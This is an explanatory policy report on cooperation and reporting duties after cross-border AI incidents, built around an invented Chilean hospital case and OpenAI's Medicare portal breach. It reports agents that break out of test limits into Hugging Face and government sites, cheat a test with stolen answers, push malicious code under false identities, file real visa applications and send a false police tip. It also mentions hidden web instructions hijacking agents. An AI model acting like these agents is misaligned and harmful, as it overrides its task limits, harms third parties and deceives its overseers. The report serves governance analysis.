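# Cooperation and mutual assistance in cross-border AI incidents

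## What a cross-border AI incident is and what help can consist of

A cross-border AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, or nearly does, and the developer, the system, the victim and the means of stopping it are not all in the same country. Several came to light in 2026. They involved AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own with tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI's agents got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that both events happened during testing, before the systems had reached any customer.

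Both were control incidents: an agent took a significant action that broke the limits of its task or of human oversight, and no operator or attacker was directing it. A cross-border incident can also begin with a criminal who uses a model to attack a foreign bank. In either case, the people who can stop the system, explain it and repair the damage often live outside the victim's country and work for a private company, in many cases a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models). In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments and companies accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

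### Four locations

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), the record of a closed-door meeting of 36 experts in London, describes a problem involving three countries: an incident in one, a model from a second, and computers in a third. The tests of 2026 add a fourth, because developers hire outside evaluators to probe their models, and they or the evaluators rent machines from cloud providers. The company that holds the records or can shut the system down may therefore be in yet another country. The four are the developer's country, the country where the system runs, the victim's country, and the country of an outside evaluator or cloud provider.

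In this invented case, all four differ. A company in Canada trains a model and hires a testing firm in Britain to find out how well the model can attack computer networks. The firm runs the model as an agent on rented machines in Finland. One Friday night, a wrong network setting leaves the test open to the internet, and the agent breaks into the appointment system of a hospital in Chile and starts changing records.

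The hospital's technicians see the changed records and a Finnish address. They do not know that an AI agent is involved, and they control only their own machines. The cloud company in Finland could cut the agent off within minutes, but it sees only a paying customer using its processors. The testing firm has a log of every command, but nobody will read it before Monday. The Canadian developer could withdraw the firm's access to the model, and its engineers are best placed to explain the agent's behaviour, but they have not heard of the break-in. Chile's government can give orders to the hospital but has no officers in the other three countries. One telephone call between the right people would probably end the incident if each party had a contact point for the others, meaning a named office or person who can receive an urgent message and act on it.

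The case is invented, but published work describes the same split. According to The Future Society, developers know how a model behaves while the companies that deploy it see its effects, and confidentiality clauses in their contracts typically keep each side from seeing the other's data. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which applied a set of criteria for international escalation to ten incidents, similarly found that a developer may observe the dangerous event, such as the theft of a model's parameters, without seeing the harm that follows outside its own systems. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha) also points out that no regulator, laboratory, cloud provider or infrastructure operator has authority over all the domains that a response would have to cover. Within governments, AI safety institutes have technical expertise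 but no enforcement powers, while regulators tend to have the powers but lack the expertise.

A definition based on location covers many incidents. Gomez and colleagues use a narrower test, which is whether containing the incident requires international coordination. If the Chilean hospital could block the Finnish address and restore its records from a backup, the case would fail that test, even though it involves four countries. The narrower test suits an international body that must decide which incidents deserve its attention. It is less useful to a victim on the first night, who can see a foreign address but cannot yet tell whether blocking it will be enough.

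Location is also a weak criterion for harms that have no beginning and no single place. Gomez and colleagues, for example, cite OpenAI's figure of about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users who show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Harms from a product used almost everywhere always meet any cross-border criterion, so the criterion cannot distinguish between them. Such harms need monitoring over time more than an emergency call, and the word "event" in the definition excludes most of them.

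### The kinds of help, in the order a victim needs them

The hospital first needs to be warned that an AI agent is in its network, and told when it got in and which accounts it has used. Whoever notices first can give this warning. That is usually the developer, the evaluator or the cloud provider, and they risk little beyond embarrassment and legal exposure by giving it. The warning becomes less useful with every hour of delay. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide for themselves how, when and what to report after an agent escapes its limits. Notification means telling a victim or an authority that an incident has happened, and assistance means any help beyond that.

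Next the victim needs information and evidence: the agent's logs, the instructions it had, the exact version of the model, and a list of the other systems it reached. The developer, the evaluator and the cloud provider each hold some of this, and the victim's own records supply the rest. According to The Future Society, investigators often cannot tell which AI system was involved or how someone had modified it. *Physical AI* (2026), which covers robots and other machines controlled by AI, lists what would make sharing this evidence across borders workable, including event records in compatible formats and reliable ways to identify a model. It adds that none of this requires companies to publish all their records.

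Responders may need to stop the system before they have collected the evidence, but switching off a rented machine can erase the memory that investigators want to examine. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can cut off access from anywhere in the world. The cloud provider can shut down the machines. A government with authority over either of them can order it to act, though such an order can affect more people than it targets. According to Biometric Update, a US directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters and run it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Only the person running a copy, or that person's cloud provider, can stop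 it.

Help can also consist of technical tools and staff, such as software that finds what the agent left behind, specialists who can read its logs, and people to rebuild the hospital's systems. Private security firms have most of these tools and staff, along with the computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) that countries and large companies maintain. Unlike these groups, the developer has people who know the model. Mengesha assigns rollback and patches to the developer, and incident response to the company or platform that deployed the system. Mengesha also rates this whole side of AI governance as ad hoc or underdeveloped compared with the work on prevention.

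The last form of help is money for repairs, lost income and compensation. It may come from the developer, the testing firm, their insurers, the hospital's insurer or, in the end, the Chilean treasury. It is uncertain whether the hospital can claim any of it from those at fault. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in legal liability for harm by AI agents, especially for model developers. Compensation also depends on the earlier help, because in most countries a claimant has to prove that a particular party was careless, and the hospital can hardly do that without the testing firm's logs.

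### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three activities in its title, which discussions of AI incidents often conflate, by timing, direction, purpose and the people involved. The brief, dated 12 May, comes from an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

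Information sharing is the continuous exchange of findings about risks among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting follows an event that meets a set definition. The company sends a formal notice to a designated authority within a fixed period, usually because a law or an order requires it. Incident response is the real-time work of containing the incident, limiting the damage and recovering. The Canadian developer would have been sharing information if it had told its competitors in the spring that its agents tend to probe for open network settings. Filing a form with a regulator the week after the incident is reporting, and making the call that gets the Finnish machines switched off is response.

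The distinction is useful, but it also shows how little the brief says about victims. Sharing benefits the participants, and the Forum's own arrangement, a voluntary agreement from March 2025, is currently a pilot among its members. Reports go to an authority. The brief puts the developer's own technical, legal and security teams in charge of the response and mentions lawyers, forensic consultants and security contractors who might support them. It mentions victims only as "affected parties" in a table of actors. A developer could therefore share, report and respond properly while the hospital learned of the agent from a newspaper, so notifying the victim needs a separate rule.

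The Forum also warns in its brief that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond, and that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a reporting duty. It asks for narrow, precise definitions of a reportable incident. That request should be treated with caution because the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports. The Future Society instead recommends broad definitions, with duties that grow with the severity of the incident. It agrees with the Forum about capacity, reporting that many organisations have never tested their response plans and that the working relationships needed for a fast response take years to build. A government also could not expect reports to be sent to the Frontier Model Forum, which stated at a US National Institute of Standards and Technology workshop two days after the brief that it takes no part in mandatory incident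 reporting.

### Four degrees of obligation

Someone who is able to help is not necessarily obliged to. Promises of help differ in what they require of the giver, and official language tends to obscure these differences.

| Degree | What the giver owes | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to give specified help | The help itself, as the rule describes it | A lift company's contract obliges it to send a mechanic within two hours. If nobody comes, the owner of the building can sue. |
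| Duty to cooperate | Consultation, an answer and good faith; the help itself stays at the giver's discretion | An employer must consider a request for part-time hours and give reasons, and may still refuse. |
| Published pledge without sanction | Nothing that anyone can enforce; a refusal costs reputation | The residents of a street sign a notice promising to clear snow for their older neighbours. |
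| Voluntary offer | Nothing | A neighbour offers to lend her ladder and may change her mind. |

Readers are most likely to overestimate the duty to cooperate. A company can breach it by ignoring a request or stalling in bad faith, but it can satisfy the duty by refusing promptly and honestly and giving reasons, which leaves the hospital no better off. Lawyers who want the logs handed over within a day have to write that in as a specified duty.

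The Paris Declaration of November 2026 is a published pledge in which companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere undertook to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down their systems when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. It therefore covers two of the five kinds of help, the warning and the shutdown. BetaKit adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, and that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, does not object to the content but expects the declaration to fail without regulators to follow it up. The declaration is too recent to test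 his forecast. China's Shanghai Declaration of 2024 and its Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025 have the same standing, since *Physical AI* classes them as policy initiatives without binding force.

A government's appeal to companies creates no duty either. *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a digest by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, reports that in October 2026 the White House called on AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any resulting harm. A developer that then pays for a victim's repairs does so voluntarily and can stop.

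"Voluntary" can mean that parties choose whether to join an arrangement, or that its terms are not binding. Signing the Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 was optional, but the agreement limits what a recipient may do with the information it receives. Similarly, a developer could freely sign a contract that obliges it to send engineers to any hospital its agents damage.

### Whom a treaty binds and whom a statute binds

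A treaty binds the states, and sometimes international organisations, that have joined it, and a company is not a party. Suppose Canada and Chile agree by treaty that each will make its AI developers help victims in the other country. If Canada's parliament passes no law to implement the treaty, a Canadian developer can normally refuse to help a Chilean hospital without breaking any rule. Chile can complain to Canada that it has breached the treaty, but Chile has no claim under the treaty against the company. Courts in some countries apply treaties directly, but only where the text is precise enough to work as a rule, and a general promise of assistance between governments rarely is.

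A Canadian statute would let a Canadian authority order the developer to hand over logs or cut off access, and fine it for refusing. The US directive of June worked this way, since Anthropic is an American company and subject to US jurisdiction. The British testing firm and the Finnish cloud company would still owe Chile nothing under this treaty, because their countries never joined it.

Chile could also pass a law that covers foreign developers. Its effect would depend on whether Chile can reach the company through an office, a bank account or customers the company wants to keep. A developer that sells to Chilean firms has something to lose there, but a small testing firm in Britain probably doesn't. The European Union's AI Act has this kind of reach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the Act, though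 future incidents may not be. A developer therefore normally has a duty to help a foreign victim only if a country that can reach it imposes one by statute, or if the developer has bound itself by contract.

A law that reaches a company across a border can compel it to help only if the law's text requires help. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian, reports that after the Medicare portal breach Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review and agreed to consider six obligations for AI companies. The companies would have to maintain safety controls, manage serious risks, notify the government of incidents promptly, admit independent assessors, publish their safety frameworks and respond to changes in the rules. None of the six would require a company to help the agency whose portal the AI agent entered.

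## Deciding whether an incident must be reported

Legislators have written far more rules about reporting AI incidents than about helping the victims, so reporting is usually the first legal duty a developer's lawyers look for. In the first hours, they have to decide whether the event meets a legal definition of a reportable incident, whose law applies, which authority to notify and by when, while the developer's engineers may still be working out what the agent did.

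Most deadlines run from the day the company discovers the incident, which can be months after it happened. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the department heard in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months. Under a rule that counts from discovery, most of that delay would not count against the company, and developers that monitor their agents poorly would have more time after an incident to report it.

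### Three state laws with one definition

In the United States the binding rules on AI incidents come from the states. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". All three define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. An event qualifies if it fits one of four descriptions:

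- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

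SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

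The states' reporting deadlines differ even though they share a definition. California gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York gives a developer 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred to report it to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has its own reporting clause, which a developer has to check separately.

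California requires a short report that gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Even if victims could see the report, they would learn little about which accounts an agent used. California's agency may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that list includes no foreign government. The 24-hour rule comes closest to an international duty, because its wording does not limit the "appropriate authority" to an American one. A developer might satisfy it by calling the police in Santiago, but it could call the police in San Francisco instead.

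### Why the Hugging Face intrusion may have fallen outside these laws

Days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Arnold and Llerena wrote for the Institute for Law & AI that the company arguably had no duty to report the intrusion under any of the three laws. The three descriptions that require actual harm do not apply, because the intrusion injured nobody and caused limited financial loss. Only the deception category could apply, and an incident must meet every part of it.

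They see arguments both ways on whether the agents' conduct was deceptive. The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating the developer. But the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and the public record in July did not show whether they had tried to hide it. In August, OpenAI and outside investigators published fuller accounts of the agents' conduct, so a regulator could now judge this point on better evidence.

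The exception for tests probably does not help OpenAI. The agents were in an evaluation, but it measured their skill at attacking software in a closed environment. As far as the two authors knew, nobody had designed it to draw out deception or an attack on a real company.

Materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest part to show. An agent that can attack computers unaided is more dangerous than one that cannot, but Arnold and Llerena observe that most improvements in capability also increase the potential harm. They consider an intrusion with limited costs and no injuries too remote from mass casualties. A regulator could answer that SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as a route to catastrophe, and that the agents had just carried out such an attack from start to finish. I think that answer is reasonable, but a company's lawyers could reject it in good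 faith, which is enough to make the reporting duty unreliable.

Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that a developer owes a report only once it knows that an agent deceived it and that the risk has grown, but only the investigation that the report would prompt can establish either. They would make the theft of a model or a loss of control reportable even without harm, extend the laws' coverage of unreleased models, and let a company send a brief notice first and the details once it has contained the incident. They would base the duty to report on which information is most likely to change the public's understanding of the risks. That test would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, but lawyers could argue over its meaning as easily as over that of "deceptive techniques". Arnold and Llerena want an agency to define the scope precisely by regulation, which it would have to do before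 the next incident.

### The federal government asks but does not yet require

In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, called for immediate disclosure. According to Hoefer, the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Hoefer names no statute, regulation or contract that would make the demand binding.

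General cybersecurity law fills little of the gap. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to issue a rule requiring companies in sectors such as energy and health to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. Securities rules give listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident they judge material. Both are aimed mainly at the company whose systems are attacked, which in July was Hugging Face. A developer whose agent attacks someone else therefore has no clear federal duty to report it as an AI incident.

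On 16 October, CISA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, describes them as a starting point that creates no new legal duty. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the agencies' document uses the term "super intelligence" because a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

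### The American definition of a control incident

The official definition of a control incident, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), covers "significant uninstructed actions" by one or more agents that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. It includes incidents during development, testing or ordinary use, even if they affect nobody outside the company.

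Another of Anthropic's disclosures fits this definition well. Hoefer recounts that a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, and nobody had hacked anything. The state laws would hardly apply to such an event, because it injured no one and posed no visible risk of catastrophe.

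The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An incident that causes no damage does not become a near-miss, because the boundary depends on what the agent did. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a volunteer to accept it. Eurasia Review treats the case as a near-miss because the volunteer refused and investigators found no harm. Under the American definition it was probably an incident, since the agent had already exceeded the limits of its task.

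The definition is narrower in one respect than a victim might expect. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the resulting actions as instructed, and therefore not as the primary cause of a control incident. Engineers need to distinguish instructed from uninstructed actions because the two require different repairs. But the distinction is a poor basis for deciding whether to warn a hospital, which sees the same altered records either way and cannot wait for the developer to establish the cause. The word "significant" in the definition also leaves room for judgement, and the agencies list severity scores as future work.

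Three of the ten practices concern reporting. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the recommended steps:

- Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders.
- Meet all existing legal reporting duties.
- Share information about control incidents and near-misses voluntarily with NIST and the NSA, and inform the public where required.

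This is the only American text discussed here that includes the victim among those to notify. The lawyers who wrote the summary expect courts, insurers and contract drafters to use the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. If they are right, failing to notify a victim could become expensive for a developer even without a statute, but the document is only weeks old and their forecast is untested.

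### The European Union

The EU's AI Act also starts from harm, but with a much lower threshold. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
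- serious harm to property or the environment

One seriously injured person is enough, and the AI system can be an indirect cause.

Article 73 applies this definition to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers must report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 has little practical effect yet.

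The relevant rule for frontier AI developers is Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article does not set a deadline in days.

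The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, turns that phrase into deadlines. Signatories send a first report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's parameters. They have 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when they learn that their model was involved. They send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Arnold and Llerena recommend a similar approach for the United States, with a short notice first and details later.

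The five-day deadline matters most for agents that break into computers, but Article 3(49) of the Act does not list cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Signatories have promised to report these breaches, while a company that never signed can argue that a break-in with no injuries and little damage is not a serious incident. The same argument can be made against Herbosch's view that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable. If the model was unreleased, a developer can also object that Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model reaches the market. That exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and lawyers could dispute whether a closed test becomes a real-world test when the agent escapes.

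No provision described here obliges a developer to tell a victim outside the EU, or that victim's government, about an incident. Under Article 78(5), the Commission and the member states may share confidential information with foreign regulators with which they have a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena cite this power as a way for American authorities to learn of incidents reported in Europe. However, the Commission and the member states decide whether to share the information, and a government without an agreement receives nothing this way.

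### China

China has the shortest deadlines, but they come from cybersecurity law and do not depend on whether AI was involved. The national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, cover organisations that build or run networks in China or provide services through them. These organisations must report incidents that the measures grade "relatively major" or higher, such as a leak of personal data about more than a million people. Operators of critical information infrastructure must report within one hour, and most other network operators must report to their provincial cyberspace administration within four hours.

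A separate Chinese rule on generative AI requires providers that discover illegal content to stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Neither this rule nor the cybersecurity measures provide for notifying a foreign victim or government. If a Chinese developer's agent damaged a company abroad without affecting Chinese networks, the cybersecurity measures would be hard to apply, because they grade incidents largely by harm to China's state, society and economy.

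| Rule | Trigger | Recipient and deadline | Duty to tell a foreign victim or government |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | State authorities. California: 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk to life. New York: 72 hours | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office, without undue delay | None; regulators may share under an agreement |
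| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office, in 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Authority where the incident occurred, in 2, 10 or 15 days | None outside the EU |
| China's 2025 measures | Cybersecurity incident graded relatively major or worse | Chinese authorities, mostly in 1 to 4 hours | None |
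| US federal practices | Control incident or near-miss | Affected parties; authorities under existing law; then NIST and the NSA | None, but they recommend telling victims |

### When to involve other countries

An authority that receives a report still has to decide whether other countries need to act. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose a procedure with three possible outcomes. Escalation mobilises an international response, an alert passes on information or offers capacity, and the remaining incidents need no international action. The authors reduced 27 candidate criteria, drawn from AI regulation and from fields such as public health, aviation and finance, to eight. An assessor works through them in order:

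1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident?
2. Does the incident fall within the agreed scope, or has the jurisdiction excluded its field, such as military use?
3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation?
4. Does it belong to a pattern of related incidents?
5. What kind of harm has it caused, and how severe is that harm on a five-level scale?
6. Is it spreading across borders in a way that one country cannot contain?
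7. Will irreversible harm have consequences in other countries?
8. If it was only a near-miss, did it reveal a weakness that other developers or countries share?

The immediate triggers at the third step apply before anyone has confirmed harm. They cover expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's parameters, and a system that has evaded its developer's control. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, explain that these cases leave little time to intervene and that no single party can see the whole path to harm. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, stolen parameters become a critical safety incident only when someone has died or been injured, by which time the copies may be anywhere.

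The framework also leaves out intent. Gomez and colleagues argue that responders can rarely determine intent in the first hours and do not need to know it to decide whether to escalate. They point to the international rules on disease outbreaks, which apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Responders therefore follow the same steps whether a criminal hijacked an agent or it strayed on its own, which suits a foreign victim better than the American distinction does.

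The authors tried the criteria on ten documented cases. Five came out as escalations:

- a Chinese-linked group's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries
- the mass production of sexualised images with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour
- psychological harm to chatbot users
- influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence
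- a network of more than 280 websites that planted Russian disinformation in AI training data

Two cases produced alerts. In one, security researchers accessed an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. The database held about 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution.

The procedure excluded three cases. Investigators had not confirmed that AI played any role in an alleged ricin plot in India. The Israeli military's targeting systems were outside the scope. The third case was OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. It was excluded because the AI was judged to be a possible source of warning, not a cause.

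The cases exposed other faults in existing rules besides the requirement of confirmed harm. Rules that assess each event alone miss damage that accumulates, as with the Grok images, where thousands of users acted without coordination. Legal criteria such as "infringement of fundamental-rights obligations" in the AI Act are hard to test under time pressure, so Gomez and colleagues want regulators to agree on measurable substitutes in advance. In a shorter workshop paper, they add that rules written for single events do not suit harms that persist without a beginning. They also argue for mandatory reporting, because developers usually see the danger first and have the least incentive to disclose it. Mandatory reporting would still miss some incidents, such as the Russian campaigns, which left no signal in any developer's systems and were found by intelligence services, journalists and media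 auditors.

In this desk test, the same people wrote the criteria, chose the cases and applied the criteria to them. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge some steps differently, and they propose exercises with outside participants. The split of five, two and three shows how the procedure sorts incidents, but there was no independent set of right answers to compare it with. None of the ten cases was a theft of parameters or an escape from a developer's own test, so the real incidents did little to test the immediate triggers, although the exercise also varied the facts of each case to see where the outcome changed. The work was finished in April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face intrusion, which would have been a better test.

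### One incident under every rule

The invented hospital in Chile shows how much the answers differ. Suppose the Canadian developer has signed the EU Code and sells the model in the EU and in all three American states, whose laws are in force and apply to it. On Monday the developer learns from the British testing firm's log that the agent deleted several hundred appointments on Friday night. The hospital has restored them from a backup, and the agent hid nothing from the firm or the developer. In the first version of the case, no patient is harmed. In the second, a patient is seriously injured because her appointment disappeared.

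| Rule | No patient harmed | One patient seriously injured |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Not reportable: no injury and no deception | Probably reportable, as a loss of control that caused bodily injury |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable, as indirect serious harm to health |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably reportable within 5 days, as a serious cybersecurity breach | The same; the injury alone would allow 15 days |
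| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Not reportable: the test agent is not a high-risk system | Not reportable, for the same reason |
| China's 2025 measures | Not reportable: no link to Chinese networks | Not reportable, for the same reason |
| US federal practices | Control incident: tell the hospital | Control incident: tell the hospital |
| Framework by Gomez and colleagues | Immediate escalation if the agent evaded the developer's control; otherwise probably an alert | The same trigger; otherwise the outcome depends on severity and spread |

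Several of these answers depend on what "control" means. The firm had told the agent to attack a test network, and a wrong setting let it reach the hospital. NIST, NSA and CISA list the exploitation of a misconfiguration caused by human error as an example, so the event fits their definition. Under the state laws, the developer's lawyers could argue that nobody lost control of the agent, because it did what it had been told but against the wrong target. The injured patient's lawyers would answer that no one had authorised an attack on a hospital and no one was able to stop it.

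The state duties fall on the developer, so the testing firm owes no report under them, even though it held the log all weekend. If the patient's injury comes to light on that Monday and poses no continuing danger to life, California's 15-day deadline falls 18 days after the break-in. The California report goes to Sacramento, and the one under the Code goes to Brussels. No rule in the table requires anyone to tell the hospital or the Chilean government.

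## Notifying victims and governments in another country

No law described so far obliges a developer to warn a foreign victim, so any warning depends on the developer's judgement and the contact details it can find. Australia has published an unusually detailed record of one such warning. On 23 November 2026, at a senator's request, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about OpenAI's breach of the Medicare statistics portal. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, puts the messages in order.

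### Ninety-two days from the breach to the Prime Minister's office

The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. An internal OpenAI agent, working without the public models' usual safeguards, was assigned to research medical spending. It entered the portal between about 4 and 5am on 19 June, Australian Eastern time (18 June in the United States), and retrieved both public and non-public data. Some early coverage, including KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), dated the breach a month later, to 18 July.

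OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing old test and training runs. At 2.42am on Thursday 10 September (9.42am on Wednesday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters), it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The agency's security team did not notice the email until 2.12pm on Friday, during a "daily sweep" of the inbox. It began validating the report on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email, or about 19 September.

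| Stage | Length | Whose delay |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record, 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had not noticed its agent's conduct, and Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion |
| Internal record to email, 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email to first reading, 10 to 11 September | 35½ hours | Services Australia, though OpenAI chose the address |
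| First reading to confirmation, 11 to 15 September | About 4 days, including a weekend | Services Australia |
| Confirmation to the Prime Minister's office, 15 to about 19 September | About 4 days | The Australian government |

OpenAI sent nothing for the first 83 of the 92 days. The 29 days are a minimum, because the documents show that the company had recorded the incident by 12 August, but it may have known earlier. They are also nearly twice the longest reporting deadline described above, 15 days. If OpenAI had sent the same email to the same neglected inbox on 12 August, and the Australian side had been just as slow, the Prime Minister's office would have known by about 21 August.

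Australia's nine days still deserve attention because Services Australia already had a Cyber Security Operations Centre that works around the clock. Its analysts spent the night of 14 September on the report. The agency had staff on duty at 2.42am on the Thursday, but the email went to an inbox they were not watching.

### What OpenAI offered and what Australia has done

In the email, OpenAI's security team described what the model had been able to read and said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. The team voluntarily offered to brief the agency's security staff and to provide "supporting evidence". According to KBIA, OpenAI also told Services Australia about the weakness the agent had found so the agency could fix it.

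Gallagher said that, even with the written material, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September, 12 days after the email. Two days later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems.

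Albanese objected to the channel as well as the delay. Contact between the company and the government had moved from a public mailbox to a conversation between the chief executive and the prime minister, and neither is suited to handling an incident. The tabled messages also show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Victims need warning before a company makes a public statement, because reporters will call them too.

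OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He said OpenAI had learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information", and to use the right channels so that several parts of a government know. The company's agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites in Australia, and OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

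*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) lists the measures Kwon announced, including immediate notification and regular updates. OpenAI can change these promises, and no outside body has tested them. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had not had to do so in Australia because it had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites. A promise to notify that applies only from discovery would also not cover the first 54 days.

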